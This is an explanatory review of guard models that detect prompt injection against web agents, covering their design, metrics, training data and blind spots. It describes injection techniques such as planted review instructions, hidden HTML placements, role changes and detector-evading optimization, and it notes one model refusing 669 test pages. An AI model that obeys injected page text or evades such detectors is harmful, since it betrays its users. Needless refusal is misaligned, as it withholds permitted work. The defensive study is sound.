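# Guard models that detect prompt injection in web agents: training, reasoning and transfer to unseen sites

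## What does a prompt-injection guard for a web agent do?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating on them. Strangers write most of those pages, and an attacker can use prompt injection, which means placing text or images on a page to make the agent follow the attacker instead of the user. A guard model, or guard, is a separate and usually smaller model that inspects what the agent sees and labels it injected or clean. Some guards output only the label or a score, while others write an analysis of the page first.

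Browser makers now build web agents into their products. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team, named prompt injection as the main new threat to all such browsers. The injection can come from a malicious site or from other people's content on an honest site, such as an embedded frame or a user review.

### One step of a web agent

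*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a web agent's work as a loop. The user gives an instruction $I$. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, made up of a screenshot and the page's HTML, processed to keep the visible text and drop styling and scripts. The agent combines the instruction, the observation and its memory of earlier steps into an updated internal state, $s_t = U(I, s_{t-1}, o_t)$. It then uses that state to pick an action, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, such as a click. The browser carries out the action, the page changes, and the loop starts again.

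Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a quiet kettle for under £40. The agent opens a product page, and its observation includes the price, the specifications and a few dozen reviews. One review praises the spout, then includes an instruction for any shopping assistant to put the same maker's £90 kettle in the basket. A human shopper would ignore this. The agent receives it in the same input as the user's request, and if it treats the sentence as an instruction, it proposes a click that looks normal, in a browser that is working correctly, but adds the wrong kettle.

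Prompt injection works because language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, so an attacker can deliver instructions through the data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) explains this in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and compares it to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Wrapping a web page in markers that label it as data does not solve the problem, as the software developer Willison (2025) explains in his series of posts *Prompt injection*. Software cuts all text into numbered fragments called tokens before a model processes it, and the model receives the markers and the page as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for data.

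The agent also cannot ignore every instruction on a page, because it needs some of them to do its task. Shops tell visitors to choose a size before adding an item to the basket, and support pages are mostly instructions. The review differs from the shop's own instructions because a stranger wrote it to divert the agent from the user's task, and the agent cannot tell that from the grammar.

Prompt injection can do more harm than making an agent choose the wrong kettle. Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying that some attackers only want to bias an agent's opinion while it shops, while others want it to fetch and leak private data or login credentials.

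### Why a second model does the checking

A guard only judges the page and has no task to complete. Warning the agent itself would be the simplest defence, but Chen and colleagues argue that this works badly because the agent's reasoning is tied to completing its task, so it puts following instructions ahead of safety analysis.

Their measurements give this argument some support. They ran agents on VPI-Bench, a benchmark of pages with visible injections, and recorded the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's aim. On the benchmark's Amazon tasks, the rate for an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Pro was 96.5% with no defence and about 93% with a warning in its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. With GPT-4o as a separate guard, the rate dropped to 22.8%. For an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the warning coincided with a rise from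 31.7% to 42.2%, and the GPT-4o guard reduced the rate to 10.6%.

These models are old, so the absolute rates are out of date. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the guard from the agent, because the experiment never used the same model in both roles. A guard can also stop the task, which a warning cannot do, and a guard that refused every page would reduce attack success to zero but make the agent useless. Still, the drop in attack success is large, even though GPT-4o had no special training as a guard.

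Chen and colleagues give WebAgentGuard the user's instruction along with the screenshot and the processed HTML. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later guard from largely the same group, uses the same inputs and states that the guard has no access to the agent's internal reasoning. The instruction matters because a line such as "download the installer" is suspicious if the user asked for a kettle but not if they asked for software. Reading the page also exposes the guard to the attacker's text, which may target the guard as well as the agent.

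### The parallel guard and the gateway

Chen and colleagues propose sending the observation to the agent and the guard at the same time. While the agent chooses its next action, the guard outputs a binary signal $g_t$, equal to 1 for permission and 0 for refusal. Guards are usually much smaller than agents, so the guard can finish first and add no delay.

The two outputs meet at what the paper calls the Action Gateway. If $g_t = 1$, the browser executes the proposed action. If $g_t = 0$, the system asks the user, whose answer is $h_t$. The action still runs if the user approves it ($h_t = 1$), and otherwise the task ends:

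$$e_{t+1} = \begin{cases} T(e_t, a_t) & \text{if } g_t = 1, \text{ or if } g_t = 0 \text{ and } h_t = 1 \\ \text{END} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $e_t$ is the state of the web environment and $T$ is the change that the action makes to it. The guard can only pause an action, and the user can overrule the guard. It never edits the page or suggests a better action.

The guard judges only the page and ignores the proposed click. On the kettle page, a guard that spots the review therefore refuses permission even if the agent ignored the review and chose the right kettle. It is worse if the guard misses the review and the agent absorbs it, because the agent's state carries over from step to step and the stranger's instruction may still influence it on the checkout page. The checkout page itself is clean, so a guard that sees only the current observation will approve it, and the purchase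 goes through. Because $g_t$ depends on $o_t$ and not on $s_t$, it is especially important to catch the injection when the agent first encounters it.

Parker describes two kinds of check in Chrome. A classifier inspects every page for injections in parallel with the planning model, much as WebAgentGuard does, and a separate "User Alignment Critic" runs after planning to judge whether the proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered page, so page text cannot reach it directly. In the checkout case, it would at least be evaluating the relevant action, an order for a £90 kettle from a user who wanted to spend £40. Parker concedes that the critic has less context to work with.

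### Injection and jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the attacker is the user. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions. In the kettle case, the user is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who controls something the model reads. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and reserves "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by users. These terms are not settled. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note on an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy, Willison objected that the taxonomy wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection.

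A jailbreak guard checks for content that is harmful in itself, and a request to put a different kettle in the basket contains none. Chen and colleagues made test pages by inserting sentences from Alpaca, a public collection of mostly everyday instructions, into ordinary pages. Most of these sentences would be harmless if the user typed them. On those pages, Llama Guard 3 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter safety model from Meta, detected 1.4% of the injections, and GuardReasoner-VL, a guard trained to reason about harmful requests, detected 0.2%. Cao and colleagues tested the same two models on different pages and recorded a detection rate of zero for both.

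The exact figures deserve caution. Both papers tested Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, on EIA, a benchmark of pages that try to draw private data out of web agents. Chen and colleagues report that it caught 92.79% of the injected pages, while Cao and colleagues report 0.85%. The papers share eight authors, but the teams may have prepared the pages or prompted the classifier differently, which could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a single published score for another team's guard is weak evidence about that guard. A guard built against jailbreaks may miss injections, so a buyer should test it on web pages before relying on it.

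### Measuring a guard

Every page a guard judges falls into one of four groups: injected and flagged (a true positive, TP), injected and missed (a false negative, FN), clean and flagged (a false positive, FP), or clean and passed (a true negative, TN). The usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

- Recall is the share of injected pages that the guard flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is the share of clean pages that it wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN).
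- Precision is the share of flagged pages that really are injected, TP / (TP + FP).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

F1 is convenient for ranking models, but guards with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. The main test set of Chen and colleagues has 500 injected and 500 clean pages. GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a guard, flagged 249 of the injected pages and none of the clean ones, which gives 49.8% recall, perfect precision and an F1 of 66.5. Prompt Guard 1, the predecessor of the classifier above, had a slightly higher F1 of 68.1, with 93.4% recall and 53.6% precision. Those two figures imply that it flagged about 405 of the 500 clean pages, a false positive rate of 81%.

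Recall alone can also mislead. The samples that the WebAgentGuard paper takes from VPI-Bench and EIA are all injected, so they measure only recall, and a guard that flagged every page would score 100% on both.

A guard's score also depends on how closely the test pages resemble the training pages. An out-of-distribution test uses sites, attacks or formats that differ from the training data in a stated way, and the kind of difference matters. Cao and colleagues, for example, trained their guard on pages from 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms, then tested it on 50 other addresses and 6 other platforms. The test sites were new to the guard, but the attacks were more familiar because the same procedure generated them for both sets. To test the guard on less similar material, the team used benchmarks that other researchers had built, including EIA and VPI-Bench.

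### Rare attacks and false alarms

Precision depends on how common injected pages are, which no guard controls. In an invented example, an agent's users visit 100,000 pages, 10 of which contain an injection. (The true rate will vary with where agents go.) A guard with 98% recall catches 9.8 of the 10 on average. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 clean pages. Fewer than 10 of the roughly 1,010 alarms are real, so precision is about 1%.

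| False positive rate | Injected pages flagged | Clean pages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 | about 1,000 | about 1% |
| 0.25% | 9.8 | about 250 | about 4% |
| 0.01% | 9.8 | about 10 | about 50% |

The middle row uses the false-alarm rate that Cao and colleagues measured for one version of their guard on ordinary browsing tasks. Even at that rate, about 25 of every 26 alarms are false. For half the alarms to be true, the guard would have to wrongly flag only about one clean page in ten thousand. Raising recall from 98% to 100% would barely change any row.

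Under the gateway rule, each of these alarms interrupts the user with a question. A user who has approved a hundred harmless pages in a row will probably approve the next one without looking, and then the guard's refusal has no effect. Tasks with more pages are also more likely to be interrupted. If false alarms were independent across pages, a task of ten clean pages would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm at a false positive rate of 1%, and about a 2.5% chance at a rate of 0.25%.

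None of this shows up in a test set where half the pages contain injections. On such a set, a guard with 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 99%, compared with 1% in the example above. The larger version of WebAgentGuard has a reported precision of 100%, which means that it flagged none of the 500 clean pages in the test. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, fewer than one in fifty alarms would be real on the 100,000 pages of the example.

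## How do guards that give only a verdict work?

A verdict-only guard is usually quick because language models write one token at a time and a verdict takes one token or none. The guards that need the least compute classify a passage by its wording, while others measure how the passage affects a language model. Guards designed for the web may also use the page's structure or a screenshot.

### Classifiers that judge the wording

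A text encoder is a small language model that turns a passage into a list of numbers, $h$, instead of continuing the text. To make a guard, a developer adds a classification head, a small layer that converts those numbers into a probability for each label:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training on labelled examples adjusts the encoder and the weights $W$ and $b$ until the correct labels tend to get high probabilities. Once trained, the guard flags any text whose probability of being an attack exceeds a threshold.

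Meta's Prompt Guard 1 (2024) gives only a verdict. According to its model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, it is an encoder with 86 million parameters, plus 192 million for its vocabulary, and can run without a graphics processor. It has three labels: "jailbreak" for text that openly tries to override a model's instructions, "injection" for commands that seem out of place or address a language model, and "benign" for everything else. For third-party content such as web pages, Meta recommends adding the jailbreak and injection probabilities. A comment in the sample code describes the sum as the probability that a text contains any embedded instructions, "malicious or benign".

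That target suits documents that should contain no instructions, but most shops and support sites contain some. This may be why Prompt Guard 1 flagged about four-fifths of the clean pages in the test by Chen and colleagues. It also did worse on unfamiliar attacks in Meta's own tests. On data from the same sources as its training set, it caught 99.5% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.8%. On indirect injections from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark outside the training data, it caught 71.4% with a false positive rate of 1.0%.

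Prompt Guard 2 (2025) has a narrower target than its predecessor. According to its model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, Meta dropped the injection label because the objective was "too broad to be useful". The new model flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or likely to succeed. Meta also added a penalty to the training objective that stops the model from fitting the harmless training examples too closely. On a private benchmark of jailbreaks, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% for the old model to 97.5% for the new one. Meta now tells developers to migrate to version 2. A 22-million-parameter version takes about 19 milliseconds per passage on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 92 for the larger one, but its recall on the same benchmark is 88.7%.

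These recall figures are for jailbreaks, not injections. The kettle review need not mention any earlier instructions, so Prompt Guard 2 could let it through and still be working as Meta designed it. In tests by Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *AlignSentinel*, Prompt Guard 2 missed between 70% and 100% of the injections placed in text that tools return to an agent, depending on the subject area, with the 100% in shopping. Its false positive rate rounded to zero in every area.

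Both versions read at most 512 tokens at a time, so a developer has to cut a long page into segments and scan each one. A page of 20,000 tokens needs 40 segments. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments, and these errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm on about a third of clean pages that long. Cutting up the page also removes context, and the classifier never receives the user's instruction.

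### Over-defence

A classifier can learn which words are common in prompt injections without learning what makes a text an attack. It then labels harmless sentences malicious because they contain those words, an error that *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls over-defence. For example, ProtectAI v2, a widely used open classifier, flagged a programmer's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning, with most of its attention on the word "ignore".

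Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of ordinary requests, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing the remaining trigger words, and people checked them. The test has 339 sentences in three equal groups, with one, two or three trigger words per sentence.

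The same paper introduces a guard called InjecGuard, which its developers later renamed PIGuard. The table compares it with other models on NotInject, on other harmless text and on attacks.

| Guard | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
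| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

NotInject's 339 sentences contain no attacks, so its scores are meaningful only alongside the last column. Prompt Guard 1 let through just 3 of the sentences. Llama Guard 3 let through nearly all of them but caught few attacks.

PIGuard uses the same kind of encoder as the other small classifiers and differs mostly in how it was trained. Li and Liu first trained it on about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,700 injections. They then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the model labelled as one revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of these tokens. Li and Liu then retrained the model from scratch with the sentences included, which raised its pass rate on NotInject from 64.3% to 87.3% and its attack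 detection slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing model on the new sentences raised the pass rate only to 68.1%.

Li and Liu had earlier made the problem worse by adding 435 generated examples to the training data to cover formats such as HTML, email and CSV files. Attack detection rose by almost six points, but the pass rate on NotInject fell by eleven. Adding attacks to a training set can therefore make a guard flag more harmless text, unless the set also contains harmless text with similar wording.

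PIGuard may improve less on real pages than it does on NotInject. Li and Liu kept the test sentences out of training, but they wrote them with the same model and prompt they used for the corrective training sentences. A human-written help page could use trigger words in quite different contexts. Even on NotInject, PIGuard flags about 43 of the 339 harmless sentences.

### Detecting an injection by its effect on a model

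Known-answer detection ignores the wording and tests whether a text can hijack a language model. The detector picks a random secret key $k$ and writes an instruction $d(k)$ telling a detection model to repeat the key and ignore whatever follows. It appends the suspect text $x$ and checks the detection model's output, $g$:

$$\text{flag } x \quad \text{if} \quad k \notin g(d(k) \,\Vert\, x)$$

Here $\Vert$ joins the two texts. If the key is missing, the detection model probably followed an instruction in $x$ instead. The key changes each time, so an attacker can know how the test works without knowing the key.

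The test fails when the detection model resists an injection that hijacks the agent. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detection model to be easier to hijack, using a game with alternating turns. On the attacker's turn, an optimization procedure revises injected texts so that they still control the agent's model but the detection model still repeats the key. On the defender's turn, training updates the detection model so that it omits the key on those texts and repeats it on clean ones. DataSentinel's only useful output is the key, so it writes no reasoning.

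Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven tasks, such as summarization and spam detection, and report false positive rates near zero and miss rates of at most 7%. Ordinary known-answer detection missed up to 21% of some optimized attacks. DataSentinel is weaker when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. For example, if the user asks which kettle is quietest, a review might mislead the agent into naming the wrong one. The agent is still answering the user's question, so the review may contain no competing instruction for the detection model to follow.

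Harmless instructions can cause false alarms. A model trained to follow any instruction may follow a shop's request to choose a size and leave out the key, as it would in an attack. Jia and colleagues found that DataSentinel wrongly flagged 48% of benign tool responses in the entertainment domain and 46% in the language domain, but at most 6% in each of the other six domains. False alarms were more common on web pages, and in one test DataSentinel flagged every clean page in three of five collections.

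AlignSentinel tries to separate harmful instructions from helpful ones by sorting text into three classes: text with an instruction that conflicts with the user's task (misaligned), text with an instruction that supports it (aligned), and text with no instruction. For example, a grammar tool gives an aligned instruction when it advises a writing assistant to use shorter sentences. Most detectors would tend to flag this advice because they treat all instructions as suspicious.

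The classifier doesn't read the words directly. When a language model processes text, each token gives numerical weights, called attention, to other tokens. AlignSentinel collects the weights that tokens in the suspect text $x$ give to tokens in the user's instruction $s$. For each pair of tokens $(i, j)$, this gives a vector $z_{ij}$ with one entry for every attention head in every layer of the model. Jia and colleagues observed that text with misaligned instructions gives less attention to the user's instruction. The simpler version of AlignSentinel averages all the vectors and passes the result to a small neural network:

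$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_{ij}$$

A better-performing version, Enc-first, passes each vector through an encoder before averaging them, which preserves more detail about individual pairs. Neither version outputs any reasoning.

To test transfer between subjects, Jia and colleagues divided their benchmark into two groups of four domains. They trained the classifier on coding, entertainment, shopping and teaching, then tested it on language, messaging, social media and web tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, Enc-first missed about 1% of indirect injections, and its false positive rate rounded to zero. With the groups swapped, both error rates rounded to zero. Accuracy across the three classes was lower, at 94% and 98%, but most of the mistakes were confusions between aligned instructions and text without instructions, which are harmless for a guard. The simpler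 version transferred less well in one case, when it used Mistral-7B and wrongly flagged 8% of benign responses.

These results are good, but GPT-4o generated all eight domains by one procedure, so the classifier was tested on new topics written in a familiar way. IHEval, a benchmark from other researchers, is a harder test. Enc-first made almost no errors on IHEval's tool responses but missed between 4% and 10% of conflicting instructions in user prompts, depending on the model.

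Applying AlignSentinel to a web agent would take more work. Commercial model services generally do not return attention weights, so a developer might have to run a separate open model to get them. Long pages are also difficult. With a 20-token instruction, a 20,000-token page produces 400,000 pairs of instruction and page tokens, and a 30-token injection accounts for 0.15% of them. Jia and colleagues tested tool responses rather than full web pages, and left agents that use images to future work.

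### Detectors built for pages

*BrowseSafe* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on labelled web pages to detect prompt injection. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the page into parts and questions a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task about each one. This is meant to catch a single malicious sentence in a large amount of harmless text.

WebSentinel first extracts segments where attackers might place content, such as forms, comments, emails and popups. It finds most of them by matching patterns in the HTML, but popups vary too much for this. In a test set, pattern matching found 1% of popups, while GPT-4o with a detailed prompt found all of them.

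GPT-4o then examines each segment together with a shortened copy of the page. It checks whether the segment duplicates another element, serves a purpose the page already covers, pressures or misleads the reader, or asks for sensitive data. Another check looks for signs of a normal feature, such as a cookie notice, to prevent false alarms. If any segment fails, WebSentinel flags the page and identifies the segment, which a site owner can remove.

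WebSentinel is only partly a verdict-only guard, because GPT-4o writes some text before it gives the label. It describes the purpose of the page and the segment in a sentence or two and gives short evidence for each check. The prompt forbids longer reasoning, and the model was not trained to produce the evidence.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. They measured missed attacks on EIA and false alarms on Mind2Web, a collection of ordinary pages.

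| Version | Injected pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full WebSentinel | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Without the separate checks | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Without the rest of the page as context | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Without extracting segments | 62.3% | 39.5% |

The Mind2Web sample has 76 pages, so 1.3% is a single page, but the differences are far too large to be noise. They show that how a developer presents a page to the same model can matter a great deal.

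Overall accuracy was 99.1%, but the test favours the design because the eight types of segment correspond to the five attacks in the test, and some patterns are very specific. The comment patterns described in the paper match the HTML of Reddit and GitLab, and the message pattern matches one particular label in the code. A product review on a shop with different HTML might never reach GPT-4o. The second step also omits the user's instruction, so it can check whether a segment fits the page but not whether it fits the task.

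Detectors that read HTML cannot easily read text inside images, and some agents work only from screenshots. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) detects prompt injection for these agents by combining two measurements of the screenshot. It uses no trained guard model and writes no reasoning.

The visual measurement concerns sharp changes in brightness. For each pixel, SnapGuard computes the gradient $\nabla x_{ij}$, which is large at an edge and near zero in a flat area. It then takes the variance of the gradient sizes across the image:

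$$\phi(x) = \text{Var}_{i,j}\big(\lVert \nabla x_{ij} \rVert\big)$$

Du and colleagues argue that attacks tend to smooth out local detail, so a low variance is suspicious. They chose a threshold of 4,450, aiming to flag at most 5% of clean images. Two clean examples in the paper score about 17,000, and two injected ones score 457 and 2,672.

For the textual measurement, SnapGuard runs character recognition on the screenshot twice, once as it is and once with the near-white areas inverted. Inversion can reveal pale text on a white background that a person would miss. SnapGuard then searches the combined text for patterns such as requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link and attempts to override instructions. The whole process takes 1.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, and character recognition takes up nearly all of that time.

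SnapGuard caught an average of 66% of injected images across eight attacks. Without the visual measurement, it caught 49%. When Llama 3 8B, a general language model, replaced the text patterns, SnapGuard caught 37%, and its false positive rate rose from 9% to 18%.

The visual signal may reflect the test images more than the injections. A sparse login page would have a low variance even if it were clean, while one injected sentence among dozens of kettle reviews would hardly change the variance. The text patterns are too broad, because they also match ordinary requests to click links and enter passwords. Du and colleagues report a false positive rate of 14% on clean screenshots, as opposed to pictures with text in them.

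### Prompting an off-the-shelf model

*PromptArmor* (2025) uses no detector training or page-specific rules. A developer carefully prompts an existing language model to check whether the suspect text contains an injection. If it does, the model identifies the injected part and the system removes it before the agent reads the rest. Including the user's task can help the model detect an injected instruction that has no suspicious wording, because the model can compare the instruction with the task. The method does not require a written analysis, although a reasoning model might produce one.

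PromptArmor removes the suspected injection and lets the agent continue, whereas the gateway described by Chen and colleagues stops and asks the user. A false alarm in PromptArmor therefore causes no interruption, but it may silently delete a legitimate instruction that the agent needs. A developer can improve PromptArmor by switching to a better model, without collecting new training data, but the guard requires an extra call to a large model for each text.

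Popups have been a consistent weakness. Wang and colleagues found that PromptArmor, using GPT-4o, missed 65% of pages from one popup attack. When Du and colleagues gave it text recognized from screenshots, it missed every popup. Many legitimate popups also tell visitors to click something, so the wording alone may not reveal the attack. Giving PromptArmor the segments extracted by WebSentinel lowered the 65% miss rate only to 56%. WebSentinel's own checks, which used the same model and included the page as context, missed 1%.

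| Guard | Input | Training | Output | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | Text, 512 tokens at a time | Encoder trained on attacks and harmless text | Probabilities for three labels | Flags harmless instructions and trigger words |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Text, 512 tokens at a time | As above, with a penalty to reduce false alarms | Benign or malicious | Injections that do not openly override earlier instructions |
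| PIGuard | Text, 512 tokens at a time | Encoder retrained with harmless sentences built around biased tokens | Benign or malicious | Missed 23% of attacks in its developers' test |
| DataSentinel | Text placed after a secret-key instruction | Language model trained to be easier to hijack | Key present or missing | Harmless instructions; attacks that keep the user's task |
| AlignSentinel | Attention between the text and the user's instruction | Small classifier trained on attention weights | One of three classes | Needs attention weights; no tests on full pages or images |
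| WebSentinel | HTML segments and a shortened page | None | Label for each segment, with brief written evidence | Content outside the segments it extracts |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | None, apart from setting a threshold on clean images | Flag or pass | Subtle text on busy pages; false alarms on clean screenshots |
| PromptArmor | Text, with the user's task as context | None | Decision, and the text to remove | Popups that resemble ordinary notices |

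## What data are web-agent guards trained on?

Developers of web-agent guards mostly make their own attacked pages by inserting text into clean ones. They have to decide where the pages come from, who writes the injections, what counts as a positive example and what the clean pages contain. These choices matter because a guard can learn any cue that predicts the label, even one unrelated to attacks.

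Three research teams built their training data in different ways. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, put text from real websites into generated HTML. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write whole pages for WebAgentGuard. Cao and colleagues collected real pages and built imitation platforms for WARD-Base, the main training set for their guard, WARD.

| | BrowseSafe | WebAgentGuard | WARD-Base |
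|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 14,719 | 6,375 | 177,585 |
| Pages | Real text in generated HTML | Written by GPT-5 | 709 real web addresses, 10 simulated platforms |
| Injections | Fixed patterns and rewriting by a language model | Everyday instructions from Alpaca | Written by Gemini 3 Flash |
| A positive example contains | A planted attack, usually aimed at taking data | Any inserted instruction | Text meant to draw the agent away from the user's task |
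| A clean example contains | Harmless features that resemble hiding places for attacks | Nothing inserted | Harmless text inserted through the same channels |
| Guard's input | HTML | User's instruction, visible text, screenshot | User's instruction, processed HTML, screenshot |

### BrowseSafe: real text in generated pages

BrowseSafe comes largely from Perplexity, an AI search company that makes a browser with a built-in agent. Zhang and colleagues started with 100,000 anonymized tool outputs from a working browser agent, which gave them page structures to imitate and showed how pages vary. For each example, they took text from a real website, removed identifying details and wrapped it in new HTML in one of eight template styles, so most of the wording is real.

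The injections vary in type, placement and wording. Five of the eleven attack types are basic, such as a direct order to ignore earlier instructions. Four are more advanced, such as giving the agent a new role or claiming to speak for a senior manager. The other two disguise the request as a hypothetical question or write it in another language.

Zhang and colleagues list ten places to put an injection in a web page, though they count nine elsewhere in the paper. Five are hidden from a human reader, such as HTML comments and invisible form fields, and five are visible, such as paragraphs and table cells. For the visible ones, a language model rewrites existing text so that the injection fits the page. The injection can be worded as an open command, a supposed standard procedure or text camouflaged as the page's normal content. More than 20 detection models averaged 84.9% balanced accuracy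 (the mean of recall and the share of clean pages passed) on open commands, but 74.6% on the camouflaged text.

According to the dataset card for Perplexity's *BrowseSafe-Bench*, the pipeline that builds the dataset labels a page "yes" if it put an injection there and "no" otherwise. This takes little effort and keeps the labels consistent, but the guard learns what counts as an attack from what the pipeline inserts. Zhang and colleagues say that nearly all their attacks aim to steal data or do something similar. A review that steers an agent towards a £90 kettle steals no data, so a guard trained on BrowseSafe gets few examples like it. The examples also leave out the user's instruction, so the guard can't learn to check whether a request fits the task.

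The hidden placements are useful training data only when the agent being guarded can receive the hidden text. An agent that reads raw HTML may receive an instruction hidden in a comment, but an agent that gets only the visible text will not. Training the second agent's guard to search comments would help little and could cause false alarms about text the agent never receives.

Zhang and colleagues added harmless elements, which they call distractors, to both clean and attacked pages in BrowseSafe. These are features found on ordinary websites, such as code comments, hidden fields for security tokens and invisible text for screen readers. If only the attacked pages had them, a guard could score well by flagging every page with a hidden field. They report that without such difficult clean examples, their models memorized common attack vocabulary, but they give no figures for this.

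Distractors also lowered the models' average balanced accuracy, from 90.2% on pages with none to 81.2% on pages with three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many detectors mistake complicated page structure for malice. That is plausible, but balanced accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, so the drop alone doesn't show which increased.

BrowseSafe does not pair its attacked pages with clean copies. In *BrowseSafe++*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 7,297 attacked pages in the released data, which leaves 7,422 clean ones. They warn that a detector trained on separate samples of clean and attacked pages may learn differences in topic or style instead of recognizing injections, so they use pairs of pages that differ only in the injection.

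### The BrowseSafe detector and its held-out tests

Zhang and colleagues built their detector by fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They trained it for one pass over 11,039 pages and tested it on the other 3,680. In use, the system splits long pages into chunks, checks them in parallel and flags the page if the detector flags any chunk.

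| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe, fine-tuned | 97.8% | 84.1% | 0.904 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, best setting | 93.5% | 80.1% | 0.863 |
| GPT-5, best setting | 93.0% | 79.2% | 0.855 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 98.3% | 22.1% | 0.360 |

The fine-tuned model also typically responded in under a second, while Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds. In its best setting, Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer on 669 of the test pages, and the scoring counted each refusal as flagging the page. The general models date from 2025 and were not trained on BrowseSafe. Zhang and colleagues expect that most of the models they tested would match or beat their detector after fine-tuning on the same data, so they attribute its lead more to the data than to the model.

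The detector's recall was 84.1%, so it still missed about one attack in six. The Decoder's news article *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* gives a "detection rate" of 91%, but this is probably an F1 score, since the article's figures for rival models, 35% and 85%, match their F1 scores. Zhang and colleagues say they set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, but the detector's precision and balanced accuracy imply a rate of nearly 2% on the test pages.

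They also trained versions of the detector with part of the data left out, then tested each version on the missing part.

| Absent from training | F1 on the absent material |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary split) | 0.905 |
| Some websites | 0.935 |
| Some attack types | 0.863 |
| Some placements | 0.788 |

The detector's score did not fall on new websites, but their pages had been through the same templates and injection process as the training pages, so mainly their text was new. New attack types lowered its score to Sonnet 4.5's level on the ordinary test, which removes the benefit of fine-tuning. With new injection placements, it did worse than GPT-5, without fine-tuning, had done on the ordinary test.

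These scores come from different test pages, and some placements may be harder than others. The drop of almost 12 points for new placements is still a reason to read claims of transfer carefully, because a guard can work well on a website it has never seen but miss an attack in an unfamiliar part of the page.

### WebAgentGuard: everyday instructions in synthetic pages

Chen and colleagues generated their pages because real ones are hard to collect and control at scale. They took 164 topics, such as car rentals and astronomy, from the web-traffic service Similarweb. GPT-5 supplied 230 design styles, including a corporate dashboard, a medieval parchment and a green computer terminal. For each topic, GPT-5 wrote 20 pages in random styles, and the team checked five of the 20 to confirm they were harmless. GPT-5 also wrote a user instruction for each page.

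To make a positive example, the researchers inserted an instruction from Alpaca at a random position in the HTML. They then took a screenshot showing the instruction and removed the tag attributes from the HTML. The guard therefore trains on injections that appear in both the text and the screenshot, and never on injections hidden in tag attributes.

| Use | Injected | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
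| Supervised fine-tuning | 938 | 983 | 1,921 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,675 | 1,779 | 3,454 |
| Evaluation | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs, which here include reasoning that GPT-5 wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The dataset has 3,262 clean examples, close to the 3,280 pages that 164 topics with 20 pages each would give. Most pages therefore probably appear once clean and once injected. This pairing stops the guard from using a page's topic or style to guess the label. But Chen and colleagues describe no step to keep both versions of a page in the same split, so the guard may have been evaluated on pages whose other version was in its training data.

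A positive label means only that a page contains an inserted instruction, even a harmless one, such as a request on a car-rental page for a short poem. This labeling can be reasonable, because an agent that stops renting a car to write a poem is obeying a stranger instead of its user. But it also lets the guard find positives easily by looking for a sentence that doesn't belong on the page.

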